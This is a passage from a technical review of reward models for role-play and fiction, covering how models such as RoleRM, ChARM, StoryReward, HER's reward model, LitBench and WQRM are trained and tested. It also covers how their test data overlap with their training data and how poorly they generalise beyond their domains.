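Jin and colleagues compared the same models with and without a written critique before the verdict. The critique helped the weaker models but did little for the stronger ones and sometimes made them slightly worse.

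Other details of scoring can matter more. Zhou and Li tried four ways of getting a judgement out of Qwen2.5-7B, without training it further:

- Giving each reply a grade from 1 to 10 produced 43.8% accuracy on pairs.
- Ranking all four replies at once produced 58.2%.
- Adding up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the reply's own tokens, with later tokens counting for less, produced 61.3%.
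- Asking whether the reply is good, and reading off the probability of "yes", produced 66.8%.

The model's knowledge was the same each time, yet its accuracy varied by 23 points. Ties probably cause much of the loss under grading. Two replies often get the same whole-number grade, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error, so an accuracy of 43.8% doesn't mean the model usually grades the wrong reply higher. Jin and colleagues also found that judges did 18 to 29 points better when they compared two outputs than when they graded each one separately.

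These differences affect LLM judges more than scalar reward models, whose scores have many decimal places and rarely tie. But the way a model produces a numerical score can matter as well. The Tulu 3 reward model beats the Tulu 3 model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) by seven points on RMGAP. DPO trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and the score is how much more probable the reply became as a result:

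$$\text{score}(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

Qwen3-235B is much larger and ranks the replies in words, but it is only as accurate as an 8-billion-parameter scalar model. It gives the same ranking for all three wordings of a prompt just 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar model. Zhou and Li attribute this to the difficulty of ordering four replies at once. They also shuffled the replies before showing them to the model, so sensitivity to position may have contributed.

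### Criteria that nobody states

A reward model can fail because it doesn't know what the reader wants, or because it knows and can't apply it. Pitis and colleagues separate these errors with a simple bound. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true lead of one reply over another in context $c$, and $\hat\Delta_c$ the reward model's estimate of it. If the model assumes context $\hat c$ when the real one is $c$, its error satisfies

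$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|.$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model knew the context. The second is the error added by guessing the context wrongly. Telling the model the context removes the second term, so an experiment that does this can show which error is larger.

In Personalized RewardBench, the errors come almost entirely from having to guess what the user cares about. For each of 2,830 questions, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers what the user cares about and one designed to avoid it. The best evaluator, also Gemini 3 Flash, got at most 75.9% right in any subject area. When Ma and colleagues gave it the user's criteria, it got 97.8% to 99.1% right.

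The prompt in that test contained nothing about the user, so the 75.9% accuracy doesn't show that evaluators ignore the prompt. Ma and colleagues suggest that accuracy was so far above 50% because personal wishes overlap with general ones, such as a wish for clear and practical advice. Another possible reason is that the rejected answers were slightly worse overall. People rated their helpfulness at 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen answers.

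Accuracy also depends on how the criteria are expressed. Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made most reward models less accurate, but using a separate model to turn those questions into explicit criteria recovered the loss and often raised accuracy above its original level. Similarly, the Mistral reward model in the study by Pitis and colleagues got 86.7% right when the prompt stated in one sentence what to look for, and 74.9% when this had to be inferred from the user's situation. It got 70.7% when given a general profile of the user, although that test used different labels.

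A persona prompt is more like the situation or the profile than the one-sentence criterion. "Dessa Vorn distrusts officials and speaks briefly" describes a person, and the reward model has to infer that a good reply will be short and evasive. Developers could test a simple fix, which is to have a language model turn each persona prompt into a list of requirements before the reward model scores the reply.

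The same remedy looks less promising for fiction, since explicit criteria barely helped most of the judges that Chen and colleagues tested on WritingPreferenceBench. Either the judges couldn't apply the criteria, or the criteria left out much of what made annotators prefer one story over another. Readers often can't say in advance what will move them, so much of their preference may never appear in a prompt.

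Examples might convey what a description can't. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo infer a user's profile from 32 of that user's choices. A reward model given the inferred profile agreed with 76% of the user's other choices, compared with 80% when given the true profile and 53% when given none. But the users were simulated, and GPT-4 Turbo had made their choices from written profiles. Their tastes could therefore be put into words, which may not be true of a reader's taste in stories.

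### The missing comparison

Unsuitable training data are the most likely main cause of the errors, and one way they do harm is by teaching reward models to partly ignore the prompt. The base model also contributes, but how much is unknown. Neither complete disregard for the prompt nor the lack of written reasoning explains the errors in general. For fiction, the prompt and the criteria may also contain too little information to predict readers' choices. Training on many examples of those choices might help with that, but giving the prompt more weight wouldn't.

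To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train reward models on three sets of data of equal size:

1. Ordinary comparisons between assistant replies.
2. Assistant replies that each appear under two prompts with opposite labels, and no fiction or role-play.
3. Ordinary comparisons, with some replaced by preferences about role-play and stories.

With two base models and two scoring methods, scalar and written, this makes twelve reward models, a tenth of the number Malik and colleagues trained. Each would be given the same role-play and fiction tests, with the persona prompt present, absent and swapped for another character's.

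The second dataset matters most. If it improved judgements of role-play as much as the third did, the main fault would be that reward models don't adjust their standards to the prompt, and developers could fix that without collecting role-play data. If only the third dataset helped, reward models would also need to learn what makes dialogue and stories good.

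## How are reward models for role-play and fiction built, and what do they gain?

Reward models trained on preferences about role-play or stories do much better than general ones on their makers' own tests. RoleRM picks the better role-play reply in 88.3% of RoleRMBench pairs, compared with 70.6% for the best general model. StoryReward finds the best of four stories in 75.0% of StoryRMB items, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. Two other teams focused more on the method; one changed the training loss, and the other trained a model to write out its criteria before it chooses. The size of the gains is less certain than it looks, because each team built its own test, usually from the same sources as its training data.

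### Turning rankings into pairs

RoleRM differs from other Llama reward models in its training data, which Ding and colleagues drew mostly from rankings. In about 35,000 conversations, annotators read the character profile and the dialogue so far, then ranked five machine-written replies, picking the best and worst first. Ding and colleagues asked for rankings because scores for subjective qualities vary too much between annotators.

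The Bradley–Terry loss needs pairs, and a ranking can supply them in several ways. For five replies ranked from A (best) to E (worst), the three methods that Ding and colleagues tried work like this:

| Method | Pairs taken from the ranking | Pairs per ranking | Reported total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E | 4 | about 140,000 |
| Best and worst | A–B, A–C, A–D, A–E, B–E, C–E, D–E | 7 | about 220,000 |
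| All pairs | The seven above, plus B–C, B–D, C–D | 10 | about 290,000 |

For a ranking of $n$ replies, the three methods produce $n-1$, $2n-3$ and $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. From 35,000 rankings of five replies each, the last two should produce 245,000 and 350,000 pairs. Ding and colleagues report fewer and don't explain the difference.

Training on neighbour pairs failed to converge reliably, although these pairs should be enough to teach the full ranking, since A beating B and B beating C together imply that A beats C. Ding and colleagues attribute this to neighbouring replies differing too little to give strong, consistent corrections, so the model could still put distant replies in the wrong order.

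The Bradley–Terry formula gives a sense of how noisy such pairs can be. If each reply were half a point better than the next (an invented figure), a second annotator would agree with the order of two neighbours 62% of the time, and with A over E 88% of the time. Average agreement would be 62% for neighbouring pairs, 75% for pairs that include the best or worst reply, and 72% for all pairs.

Noise may not be the only cause, because the neighbour method also produced the fewest pairs. Every run used the same settings, so the neighbour run probably made only about half as many updates as the run on all pairs. A fairer comparison would have used equal numbers of pairs.

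The other two methods worked better, though neither was stable. When the model was trained on best-and-worst pairs, its accuracy rose early and then fluctuated, possibly because it overfitted to a limited set of clear-cut comparisons. With all pairs, accuracy rose steadily for two passes through the data and fell slightly in the third.

### Cleaner labels and borrowed data

Ding and colleagues then removed uncertain comparisons, using majority votes and a second check. This made both methods train more stably and reach higher validation accuracy. Next, several experts re-examined the uncertain cases together. Ranking all five replies is hard even for experienced annotators, so the experts confirmed only the best and worst reply in each group and dropped the cases they couldn't decide. Adding the confirmed cases to the cleaned set of all pairs brought a further gain.

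The final training set has roughly 360,000 samples. About 205,000 come from the rankings and 50,000 from public role-play datasets. The other 106,500 are general comparisons: 80,000 from Skywork, 20,000 from the Tulu 3 mixture and 6,500 from HelpSteer2.

Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that assistant data need not make a reward model bad at judging role-play. RoleRM's training data included the same 80,000 pairs of assistant data that the Skywork model was trained on, yet it does far better on RoleRMBench, where the Skywork model does little better than guessing. The Skywork model apparently did poorly because of what its data lacked. The experiment doesn't establish the authors' own conclusion, that good general data can bring out a model's ability to judge subjective preferences, because they added the general data and the public role-play data in the same step.

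RoleRM scores between 80.3% and 94.0% on the seven abilities. Its lowest score is for role consistency, where general models also do worst. Ding and colleagues report an advantage of "over 24%", which is a relative gain and amounts to about 18 percentage points over the best general model.

Training on role-play does not guarantee such a result. CharacterRM, an earlier reward model for role-play released with the CharacterEval dataset, scores 61.1% on RoleRMBench. Fourteen of the 20 general models score higher, even though CharacterEval is one of the benchmark's sources.

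RoleRM may also have learned from its annotators' rankings that shorter replies are better, whoever is speaking. The annotators were instructed in the guidelines not to treat length as a sign of quality and to mark down verbose or redundant replies, typically those over about 80 words. This suits quick dialogue but not a talkative character or a narrator setting a scene.

### A margin that varies from pair to pair

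The Bradley–Terry loss treats a narrow win and a clear one alike, and it trusts every label equally. Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, changed the loss so that the lead required of the chosen reply depends on the pair. Their reward model starts from Qwen2.5-7B and keeps the ability to write text while it learns to score. Write $y_w$ for the chosen reply, $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y)$ for the negative log-probability that the model gives to reply $y$ as text. The margin is

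$$\mathcal{M} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_l) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w),$$

and the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(y_w) - r(y_l) - \mathcal{M}\big) + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

The last term, with $\alpha = 0.01$, keeps the model in practice as a writer of role-play.

The margin $\mathcal{M}$ is positive when the model assigns the chosen reply a higher probability than the rejected one. If the chosen reply scores one point higher, the first term of the loss is 0.31 when $\mathcal{M} = 0$. It rises to 0.69 when $\mathcal{M} = 1$, which strengthens the push toward a larger lead, and falls to 0.13 when $\mathcal{M} = -1$, which weakens it. Fang and colleagues interpret $\mathcal{M}$ as the model's confidence in the label, so pairs with low confidence have less influence on training.

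This could backfire in role-play. A model tuned as an assistant probably assigns a higher probability to a polite disclaimer than to a smuggler's insult. If annotators chose the insult, the margin is negative and the pair has less influence on training, even though such pairs would correct an assistant-style prior. A negative margin can mean that the label is wrong, or that the label is right and conflicts with the model's prior. Length can also affect the margin, because $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ as written sums over all the tokens in a reply, so a long rejected reply raises $\mathcal{M}$ through its length alone.

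Even so, the method improved accuracy a good deal. Experts labelled 4,873 pairs of replies for how well they fitted the character's knowledge and background, and 4,600 for attractiveness, which covers emotion, style and interaction. Fang and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each quality. The table shows the percentage of human labels each version matched, for characters in the training data and for new ones.

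| Version | Knowledge, known characters | Knowledge, new characters | Attractiveness, known characters | Attractiveness, new characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| With the margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| With the margin and writing term | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| With self-training as well | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

The complete method beats the plain model by an average of 13 points. Self-training accounts for only 0.8 points of the gain on knowledge and 1.8 on attractiveness. The score in each category seems to be based on 500 pairs, which makes the sampling error about 4 points either way, so these two gains could be due to chance.

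The writing term adds 6 to 9 points for known characters but only about one point for new ones, so it may mainly help the model remember particular characters. Fang and colleagues don't report results for the writing term without the margin, which would show how much each contributes.

The plain model is a weak baseline because its accuracy on new characters is near chance. RoleRM uses the same plain loss but was trained on about 75 times as much data, and it does very well on its own benchmark. The two tests aren't comparable, but the contrast suggests that the plain loss works when there are plenty of good labels, and that a margin matters most when labels are scarce.

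### Preferences without annotators

Because expert labels are expensive, some teams generate preference pairs automatically. In ChARM's self-training, the reward model takes pairs from a pool of 20,000 unlabelled ones and computes a confidence value for each, $Q = G + \mathcal{M}$, where $G$ is the gap between the two scores. Each round has three steps:

1. Pairs with a high $Q$ join the training set as they are, and pairs with a middling $Q$ wait for a later round.
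2. For pairs with a low $Q$, the researchers make the rejected reply worse and then add the pair. A language model can write a duller version, another character can answer instead, or the reply can lose its gestures and tone of voice.
3. The researchers retrain the reward model on the enlarged set and start again.

In one example of the second step, a boy asks the robot cat Doraemon for a gadget, and his classmate Shizuka replies that she doesn't have it. Her reply differs so obviously from Doraemon's own answer that the label is reliable, but the reward model learns little about subtle lapses of character from such an easy comparison. Removing gestures could also lead the reward model to favour any reply with stage directions.

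Self-training helped most when there were few labels. Starting from 2,250 labelled pairs, four rounds raised average accuracy from 58.8% to 62.1%, slightly above the 61.3% that Fang and colleagues got from 4,800 labelled pairs without self-training. Starting from 4,800 pairs, accuracy rose to 63.1% after two rounds but fell back to 61.3% after four. The published scores for new characters match those from the best round for each quality, so the team apparently used the test results to decide when to stop, which slightly inflates the gain.

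Xia and colleagues relied even less on annotators. They collected stories from Douban, a Chinese website, and from WritingPrompts, and assembled 93,729 pairs for StoryReward:

| Method | Pairs | Chosen story | Rejected story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readership | about 6,000 | A human story with more readers | A similar human story with fewer readers |
| Controlled rewriting | about 30,000 | A human story | The same story, partly rewritten by a language model |
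| Guided continuation | about 10,000 | A machine story based on a human text | A machine story written without that text |
| Machine comparison | the remaining 48,000 or so | A story that a larger model wrote or preferred | The other machine story |

The two stories in each readership pair come from the same genre or the same author's column. They had no common prompt, so GPT-4o wrote a premise that could have led to both. Only these pairs, about 6% of the total, are based on what readers chose. Readership also depends on things other than quality, such as how well known the author is.

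Controlled rewriting is supposed to make the story worse, for instance by giving it an ending that doesn't fit. But some of the printed instructions ask for improvements, such as more poetic language or richer inner conflict, and the human version is still assumed to be better. Xia and colleagues checked this assumption on 20 samples, which is very few for 30,000 labels.

Guided continuation replaced a simpler method, which paired the human text itself, as the chosen story, with a machine-written one. A reward model trained this way scored below 30% on StoryRMB, little better than guessing. Xia and colleagues suspect that it had learned superficial differences between human and machine prose. But a model that could recognise human writing would have picked the human story in the 509 items that contain one, and would have scored about 59% even if it guessed on the rest. The difference it learned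 must have been narrower than human versus machine writing in general, perhaps some feature of the training stories that the human stories in StoryRMB lack.

Trained on the final data, StoryReward scores 75.0% when built on Qwen3-8B and 61.4% when built on Llama 3.1 8B. Without this training, the same base models score 53.5% and 24.3% as judges. The Llama version gained more but still scored below the Qwen version, GPT-4o and Grok 3. The base model evidently matters for judging stories, although the two versions also used different learning rates.

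To see which data helped, Xia and colleagues replaced each kind in turn with pairs in which a larger model's story is labelled better than a smaller model's. The Qwen version's accuracy fell to 73.9% without the readership pairs, 72.8% without guided continuation and 69.9% without controlled rewriting. Only the last drop is clearly larger than chance variation. The five scores printed beside the 73.9% actually average 75.0%, so the readership pairs may have added nothing. Controlled rewriting helped most, possibly because the two versions of each story are so alike that the reward model can learn little from surface differences.

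### Criteria written for each scene

*HER* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a generative reward model built on Qwen3-32B. Given a scene and two replies, the model writes a few principles that suit the scene, compares the replies on each one, then chooses a winner or declares a tie. In one example, it picks a reply close to a tattooist's desperate thoughts over a plausible reply detached from the crisis.

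The researchers trained it in four steps:

1. GPT-4 read about 316,000 labelled pairs and wrote three to five reasons why the preferred reply was better. This produced 36,373 distinct principles.
2. The researchers grouped these by topic and kept the most frequent. Experts then condensed them into 51 principles covering 12 aspects of role-play.
3. A teacher model used the 51 principles as a reference while it judged new pairs and wrote out its reasoning.
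4. Qwen3-32B learned to imitate the teacher's judgements. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of 1 for each verdict that matched the label and −1 for each that didn't.

Du and colleagues compared several ways of judging replies on 4,739 pairs labelled by experts. With fixed principles and a separate score for each reply, agreement with the experts was 60.0%. Writing principles for each case raised it to 86.0%, comparing the replies side by side raised it to 88.0%, and adding written reasoning raised it to 93.0%. On these figures, case-specific principles improved agreement far more than written reasoning did.

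The 93.0% is hard to trust, however, because two experts agreed with each other only 84.0% of the time in a separate check. The judge may also have had help from the labels. In the first training step, GPT-4 knew which reply had won when it wrote its principles. Du and colleagues describe the principles in this test as "generated from preference context", which doesn't make clear whether their writer knew the winner here too. If so, the principles would have pointed to the right answer.

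The finished model was 74.0% accurate on 800 held-out comparisons, which is a more realistic guide to how well it judges. The teacher's labels also limit what the model could learn. Du and colleagues report that these labels agreed with the experts' joint verdict on 80.5% of 50 test pairs, but no whole number of pairs out of 50 gives 80.5%. It equals 161 out of 200, so the figure may include the 150 pairs they used to refine the teacher's instructions.

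Training also made the model more likely to judge one reply better on every principle, as if the overall verdict determined each judgement. With unbalanced training data, the share of mixed judgements, in which each reply won on at least one principle, fell from 18.0% to 6.2%. Du and colleagues then rebuilt the data so that 60% of the examples had wins on both sides, 30% were one-sided and 10% were ties. With the rebuilt data, the share of mixed judgements stayed near 70%, and accuracy on the 800 comparisons was 74.0%, compared with 69.9% for the unbalanced data.

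The gain in accuracy is better evidence for this remedy than the mixed judgements are, because sometimes one reply is better in every way. Even in a larger set of 76,188 judgements that Du and colleagues present as healthy, only 29.5% were mixed. In about 6% of the rebuilt training data, every principle favours one reply but the label favours the other. These examples discourage the shortcut, but they also train the model to give verdicts that contradict its own analysis, so a developer can't assume that the written reasons explain the choice.

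### What the tests share with the training data

Each reward model's developers evaluated it on a test they made themselves. The table shows what they kept separate from the training data and what the test and training data have in common.

| Reward model | Kept separate | Shared |
|---|---|---|
| RoleRM | Dialogues | Four source datasets and seven judging criteria |
| ChARM | Characters, in half of the test | The method of generating dialogues and the two qualities judged |
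| HER's reward model | Dialogues | Source novels |
| StoryReward | Machine-written premises | WritingPrompts as a source, and the assumption that human stories are better |

Ding and colleagues kept the RoleRMBench dialogues out of RoleRM's training, so its high score doesn't come from memorised answers. But the annotators ranked the training replies using the same seven abilities that define the benchmark. Some of the training pairs were also built from a human author's line and generated alternatives, much like the test pairs. RoleRM has therefore learned one team's idea of good role-play, and it might score lower on pairs chosen by people with other tastes.

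Only Fang and colleagues measured how much this kind of overlap raises accuracy. Their best models are 10 to 11 points less accurate when the characters are new, even though the new dialogues came from the same process and people judged the same qualities. The accuracy on new characters, 63% to 64%, is the relevant figure for a service whose users invent their own.

HER's data raise a similar doubt. They all derive from the novels in the CoSER dataset, so a test dialogue can come from a book used to train the reward model. Du and colleagues checked that no dialogue appears in more than one portion of the data, but they also describe shuffling individual turns before dividing the data, which would normally scatter a dialogue across several portions.

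StoryReward's training data and its test, StoryRMB, share a source and a labelling assumption. Xia and colleagues took 600 of the StoryRMB premises from the test portion of WritingPrompts, but they don't say whether the training stories exclude that portion. They also assume that the human story is better in about 30,000 training pairs and in nearly half of StoryRMB. StoryReward does better than other evaluators on the items with a human story and lags on those written wholly by machines, as one would expect if it had partly learned to favour human prose.

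Sentence length gives some support to the suspicion that StoryReward overvalues writing that looks human. It is more uneven in the stories that StoryReward's Qwen version picks, with a kurtosis 11.8% higher than in the correct choices. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that the model may treat this unevenness as a sign of quality.

A best-of-16 test avoids most of these problems. Llama 3.1 70B wrote 16 stories for each of about 100 premises from MoPS, a separate dataset. Two annotators independently ranked all 16, and a senior annotator settled their disagreements. StoryReward's pick ranked below the other reward model's pick in fewer than 30% of cases. Since one language model wrote every story, recognising human authorship couldn't help, so StoryReward must have learned something about which stories people prefer.

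In another best-of-16 test, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the stories and an LLM judge scored the selected ones. The picks of the two StoryReward versions averaged 2.72 and 2.51, compared with 2.24 to 2.36 for five general reward models. The judge used the scoring method that did very well on StoryRMB items where every story was machine-written, so it is reasonably trustworthy for stories like these. QRM, the weakest model on StoryRMB, did slightly better here than three of the other general models, so it evidently isn't the worst choice for selecting among one model's drafts.

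## How far do domain-specific reward models carry beyond their domain?

The few existing tests suggest that reward models trained for role-play or fiction don't generalize well. They can lose most of their lead on new data from the same domain. One that judges short passages of prose well does no better than guessing on whole stories. We mostly don't know how well such models still judge ordinary assistant replies, because the RoleRM and StoryReward papers don't report it.

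### CharacterRM on other role-play data

CharacterRM is the reward model that scores replies on CharacterEval, a Chinese role-play benchmark with 77 characters, and its developers trained it specially for that job. *CPO* (2025), a paper on training role-play models, lists the twelve qualities it covers, in three groups:

- **Conversational ability:** fluency, coherence and consistency.
- **Character consistency:** how much of the character's knowledge the reply shows, whether that knowledge is accurate, whether the reply invents facts, and whether the behaviour and way of speaking fit.
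- **Attractiveness:** human-likeness, communication skills, variety of expression and empathy.

CharacterRM scores 61.1% on RoleRMBench, lower than most general models, and it does poorly even where it should have an advantage. Ding and colleagues report that it scores 56.3% on role consistency and 55.9% on attractiveness, below the general models' averages of 58% and 62%. With about 70 pairs per ability, neither of its scores is clearly better than guessing. It scores highest on instruction following (72.0%), which isn't among its twelve qualities.

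Language may explain some of the weakness, since CharacterEval is Chinese and RoleRMBench also contains English dialogues. The scoring may explain more. Ding and colleagues don't say how they combined ratings of twelve qualities into one score, and a model that rates empathy and fluency separately hasn't necessarily learned which should count for more when they conflict.

Researchers still use CharacterRM to measure progress in role-play. For example, *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on it for its CharacterEval results. This is more defensible than 61% accuracy suggests, because a weak scorer can still rank two language models correctly when its scores are averaged over thousands of replies, if its errors are random. But averaging doesn't remove a bias, so a language model could gain points on CharacterEval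 by writing in a way that CharacterRM overrates.

### Learning from Reddit votes

Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *LitBench*, took their labels from readers. On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, users post stories in response to a prompt and vote for the ones they like. The researchers paired stories written for the same prompt and labelled the one with more votes as chosen. Votes also depend on luck and timing, so they kept a pair only if it met several conditions:

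- Both stories have at least 10 votes and 50 words, and at most 2,048 tokens.
- The vote totals differ by at least 25%.
- The chosen story appeared later than the rejected one, so it can't have won by being online longer.

The chosen story was the longer one in 65% of the remaining pairs. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often and the size of the length gap was balanced too. WritingPreferenceBench lacks this control. The final dataset has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

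The filtered set gave better results than two much larger sets that each lacked part of the filtering. A small reward model trained on 395,000 pairs without the timing rule levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with the timing rule but without the length balancing, levelled off at 70% and strongly preferred longer stories.

| Evaluator | Accuracy on LitBench (%) |
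|---|---|
| Llama 8B, trained as a scalar reward model | 78 |
| Best model trained to answer only "A" or "B" | 78 |
| Model trained to write its reasoning first | 72 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (judge) | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (judge) | 71.0 |
| GPT-4.1 (judge) | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (judge) | 58.1 |

An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged 58% of pairs correctly before it was trained on votes and 78% afterward, five points above the best judge. The test used 2,480 pairs, so that lead is too large to be chance, although the judges date from early 2025 and newer ones may do better. The trained model did worse when it wrote out its reasoning. Fein and colleagues suggest that reasoning adds noise when the task is to judge a narrative. The model may also have picked up mistakes from GPT-4.1, which wrote the reasoning it learned to imitate and gets only 70% of the pairs right.

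All the stories in that test came from the same forum as the training data. For a harder test, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained Llama model ranked them. Forty-six people in the United States and Britain then compared its top- and bottom-ranked stories, with 10 to 13 people judging each pair. They preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom story 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge on the Reddit pairs, performed at chance.

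The model did learn something that applies to machine-written stories, but much less than its 78% suggests. The best and worst of 64 should be the easiest pair to tell apart, so the model would probably do worse on closer pairs. Some of the drop comes from disagreement among raters. A vote total combines many readers' opinions, while the 57% counts single choices. If individual raters agreed with the majority only 70% of the time, even a model that always predicted the majority's choice would score 70%. The test also had only 40 pairs, so a few unusual stories could have moved the result by several points.

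Reddit readers also have particular tastes. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while losing ones tended to be dry or confusing. Grammatical errors seldom decided which story won. A reward model that has learned to score punchlines highly may therefore misjudge a quiet literary story, even if it predicts Reddit votes well.

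### From polished prose to whole stories

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM) on 1,000 paragraphs written by a language model and then edited by an expert. The paragraphs are 150 to 400 words long and have quality scores from 1 to 10 for the text before and after editing. The best version of WQRM learned both to pick the edited paragraph and to predict the scores.

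Chakrabarty and colleagues tested it on pairs from five sources. The table compares it with Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text that does not measure quality, and with a general Skywork model. The last row gives Xia and colleagues' results on StoryRMB.

| Test | What it compares | Chance (%) | WQRM (%) | Pangram (%) | Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic Mirror | Human and AI text | 50 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 90.3 |
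| Art or Artifice | Long stories, some human and some AI | 50 | 80.6 | 72.6 | 68.1 |
| LAMP | AI drafts and edited versions | 50 | 72.6 | 56.5 | 54.2 |
| Style Mimic | Two human writers | 50 | 67.3 | 47.3 | 34.0 |
| LM Arena | Two AI replies, rated by the public | 50 | 51.0 | 48.4 | 55.8 |
| StoryRMB | One good story and three others | 25 | 24.0 | – | 31.0 |

WQRM averages 74.3% over the first five tests, against 60.5% for Skywork. Its near-perfect score on Synthetic Mirror raises that average a lot but proves little, because a detector of AI text does just as well there. The results on edited drafts and on pairs of human writers are better evidence that WQRM recognizes good prose. Nine professional writers also tended to prefer the edits it scored highest. Chakrabarty and colleagues generated 20 edited versions of each of 100 drafts, and the writers ranked WQRM's top-scoring version against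 a random edit and the original draft. The top-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the original.

On StoryRMB, WQRM picks the best of four stories 24.0% of the time, about what guessing would give. Skywork does better, although WQRM easily beats it on prose.

WQRM was trained on edits that remove clichés, ornate phrases and needless explanation. An editor can make such edits without changing the plot, so they gave WQRM little training in what makes a plot work. Its StoryRMB results fit this explanation. It scores highest on items decided by fluency (31.1%) and lowest on those decided by coherence (16.6%, about three standard errors below chance). WQRM also scores the text without the writing prompt, so it can't assess whether a story is relevant to its premise.

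WQRM gets 80.6% of the pairs in Art or Artifice right, even though those stories run from 1,500 to 3,000 words. This is evidence against length as another explanation, although StoryRMB stories average about 3,000 words. The detector's 72.6% suggests that WQRM may get some of the Art or Artifice pairs right by recognizing human writing.

That skill didn't carry over to StoryRMB either, since a model that reliably spotted the human stories would score about 59% there. Most of the human stories are by amateurs, and WQRM may have given them lower scores for the same clichés it learned to penalize in AI drafts. If so, some of its "errors" could be reasonable judgements, since the labels on those items received little checking. Xia and colleagues also don't say which version of WQRM they used, and the versions average from 47.9% to 74.3% on the five prose tests.

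### Does skill at role-play predict skill at stories?

Apparently nobody has tested RoleRM on StoryRMB or StoryReward on RoleRMBench. But several general models have scores on both benchmarks, and if judging dialogue and judging stories were nearly the same skill, the models should rank in roughly the same order on each. Chance is 50% on RoleRMBench and 25% on StoryRMB, so the table also shows each model's score minus chance, in percentage points.

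| Model | RoleRMBench (%) | Against chance | StoryRMB (%) | Against chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B | 70.6 | +20.6 | 21.3 | −3.7 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 69.1 | +19.1 | 66.3 | +41.3 |
| InternLM2-7B | 67.7 | +17.7 | 18.7 | −6.3 |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 56.5 | +6.5 | 31.1 | +6.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 52.0 | +2.0 | 31.0 | +6.0 |
| QRM-Llama3.1-8B-v2 | 47.4 | −2.6 | 14.9 | −10.1 |

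The two InternLM2 models judge role-play about as well as GPT-4o but do no better than guessing on stories. GRM and Skywork do much worse than the InternLM2 models on role-play but better on stories. Only QRM has the same rank on both tests, last. Among the five scalar models, the rank correlation between the two tests is 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

Five models are enough to show that a developer can't choose a reward model for stories by its score on role-play, but too few to establish that the two skills are unrelated. The tests differ in several ways that could produce this result. StoryRMB's stories are hundreds of times longer than a typical line of dialogue. Its human stories also kept their original wording, while the human lines in RoleRMBench were reworded, so a model that favours polished machine prose would lose more on StoryRMB however well it understood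 plot.

RoleRM might therefore judge stories no better than the Llama model it started from, or it might do well because some of its training data covers moving a plot forward and changing scenes. It is also unclear how well StoryReward would judge dialogue. Both models already exist, so testing each one outside its domain would take only a single run.

### Back to assistant tasks

A company that trains a chatbot needs accurate reward scores for maths answers and emails as well as for role-play. If a role-play reward model had only replaced general standards with role-play ones, it would misjudge maths answers and emails, as general models misjudge fiction.

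Ding and colleagues report no score for RoleRM on RewardBench or any other general benchmark, though about 30% of its training pairs were ordinary assistant comparisons, which might have preserved its general judgement. Xia and colleagues tested StoryReward on a second set of writing prompts but describe no test outside fiction. Fang and colleagues extended their experiments with ChARM's variable margin to general tasks, but those experiments test whether the margin is a useful training method, not whether a model trained on role-play can still judge a factual answer.

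WQRM comes closest to a published answer. It scores 51.0%, no better than chance, on the LM Arena pairs, which are AI replies to writing requests with labels from members of the public. However, these pairs are hard for every evaluator that Chakrabarty and colleagues tried, and the best, OpenAI's o3, scores only 59.6%. A general model of WQRM's size might therefore have done no better.

### What specialist training does to other skills

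Evidence from other domains suggests that a specialist reward model can improve at a neighbouring task and get worse at a distant one. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained generative reward models for maths, code and safety from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. The table gives average percentage accuracy over four benchmark subsets per domain.

| Training | Maths | Code | Safety |
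|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 73.7 | 62.9 | 59.9 |
| Maths only | 83.9 | 68.6 | 56.3 |
| All three domains in one pool | 81.8 | 71.8 | 75.2 |
| A separate specialist for each domain | 86.9 | 74.1 | 76.4 |
| Specialists merged into one model | 86.0 | 73.9 | 78.6 |

Training on maths alone improved the model's accuracy on code by almost six points and lowered its accuracy on safety by almost four. Training on pooled data from all the domains fixed the weakness on safety, but in every domain the pooled model did worse than the model trained only on that domain.

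Su and colleagues explain this with a standard approximation. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of the loss on domain $d$, $\lambda_d$ that domain's weight and $\eta$ the step size. One training step on the pooled data changes the loss on domain $e$ by about

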